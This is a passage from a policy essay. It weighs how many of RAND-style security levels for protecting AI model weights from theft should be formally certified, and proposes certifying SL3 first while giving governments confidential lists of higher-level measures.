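A security level can be useful for planning even if nobody certifies it. RAND generally advises developers to carry out one level's measures properly before investing in the next, but suggests that those who need to reach several levels within a few years start early on any slow measures. A developer that is at SL2 and expects to need SL4 in three years should already be designing its next data center with isolated storage and talking to chipmakers, even while it is still reducing the number of employees with access to its weights. If the scale ended at SL3, the developer would have no warning that it needed to start preparing for SL4.

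These planning levels cost little because nobody has to pay for an assessment. RAND's five levels already work this way. Developers can argue about them, adapt them or skip one without losing a contract.

The scheme could start by certifying one level, based on SL3, and add a second, based on SL4, once there is a text that different assessors apply the same way. SL5 could follow if the draft matures and a government or developer decides that certain models must meet it. That would eventually make three levels, coincidentally the same number as CMMC 2.0. Two might be enough if assessors never learn to distinguish SL4 from SL5.

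The main objection to having fewer levels is that they hide large differences in protection. Two developers could both hold SL3 certificates even if one had barely passed and the other had also isolated its weights, used hardware to limit their output and built four independent layers of defense. A state would find the second much harder to steal from, but the certificates would look the same. Combining SL4 and SL5 would be worse, because a single "state-proof" label would cover both protection against routine espionage and protection against a billion-dollar operation.

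This is a good reason not to merge SL4 and SL5 into one certificate, but a weaker reason to certify all five levels now, because a label that assessors can't apply consistently would also mislead people. Until the higher levels are ready, an assessor could certify SL3 and give the government a confidential list of the SL4 and SL5 measures it has confirmed. There are only a dozen or so developers, so officials could read every list.

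Customers and citizens would see only that both developers had reached SL3, since publishing a list of missing defenses would help attackers. The better-protected developer would get little public credit for its extra spending and might decide not to spend the money. A government could counter this by requiring specific SL4 measures for the most dangerous models before it can certify the whole level, starting with measures that assessors can test, such as a minimum time for copying the weights.
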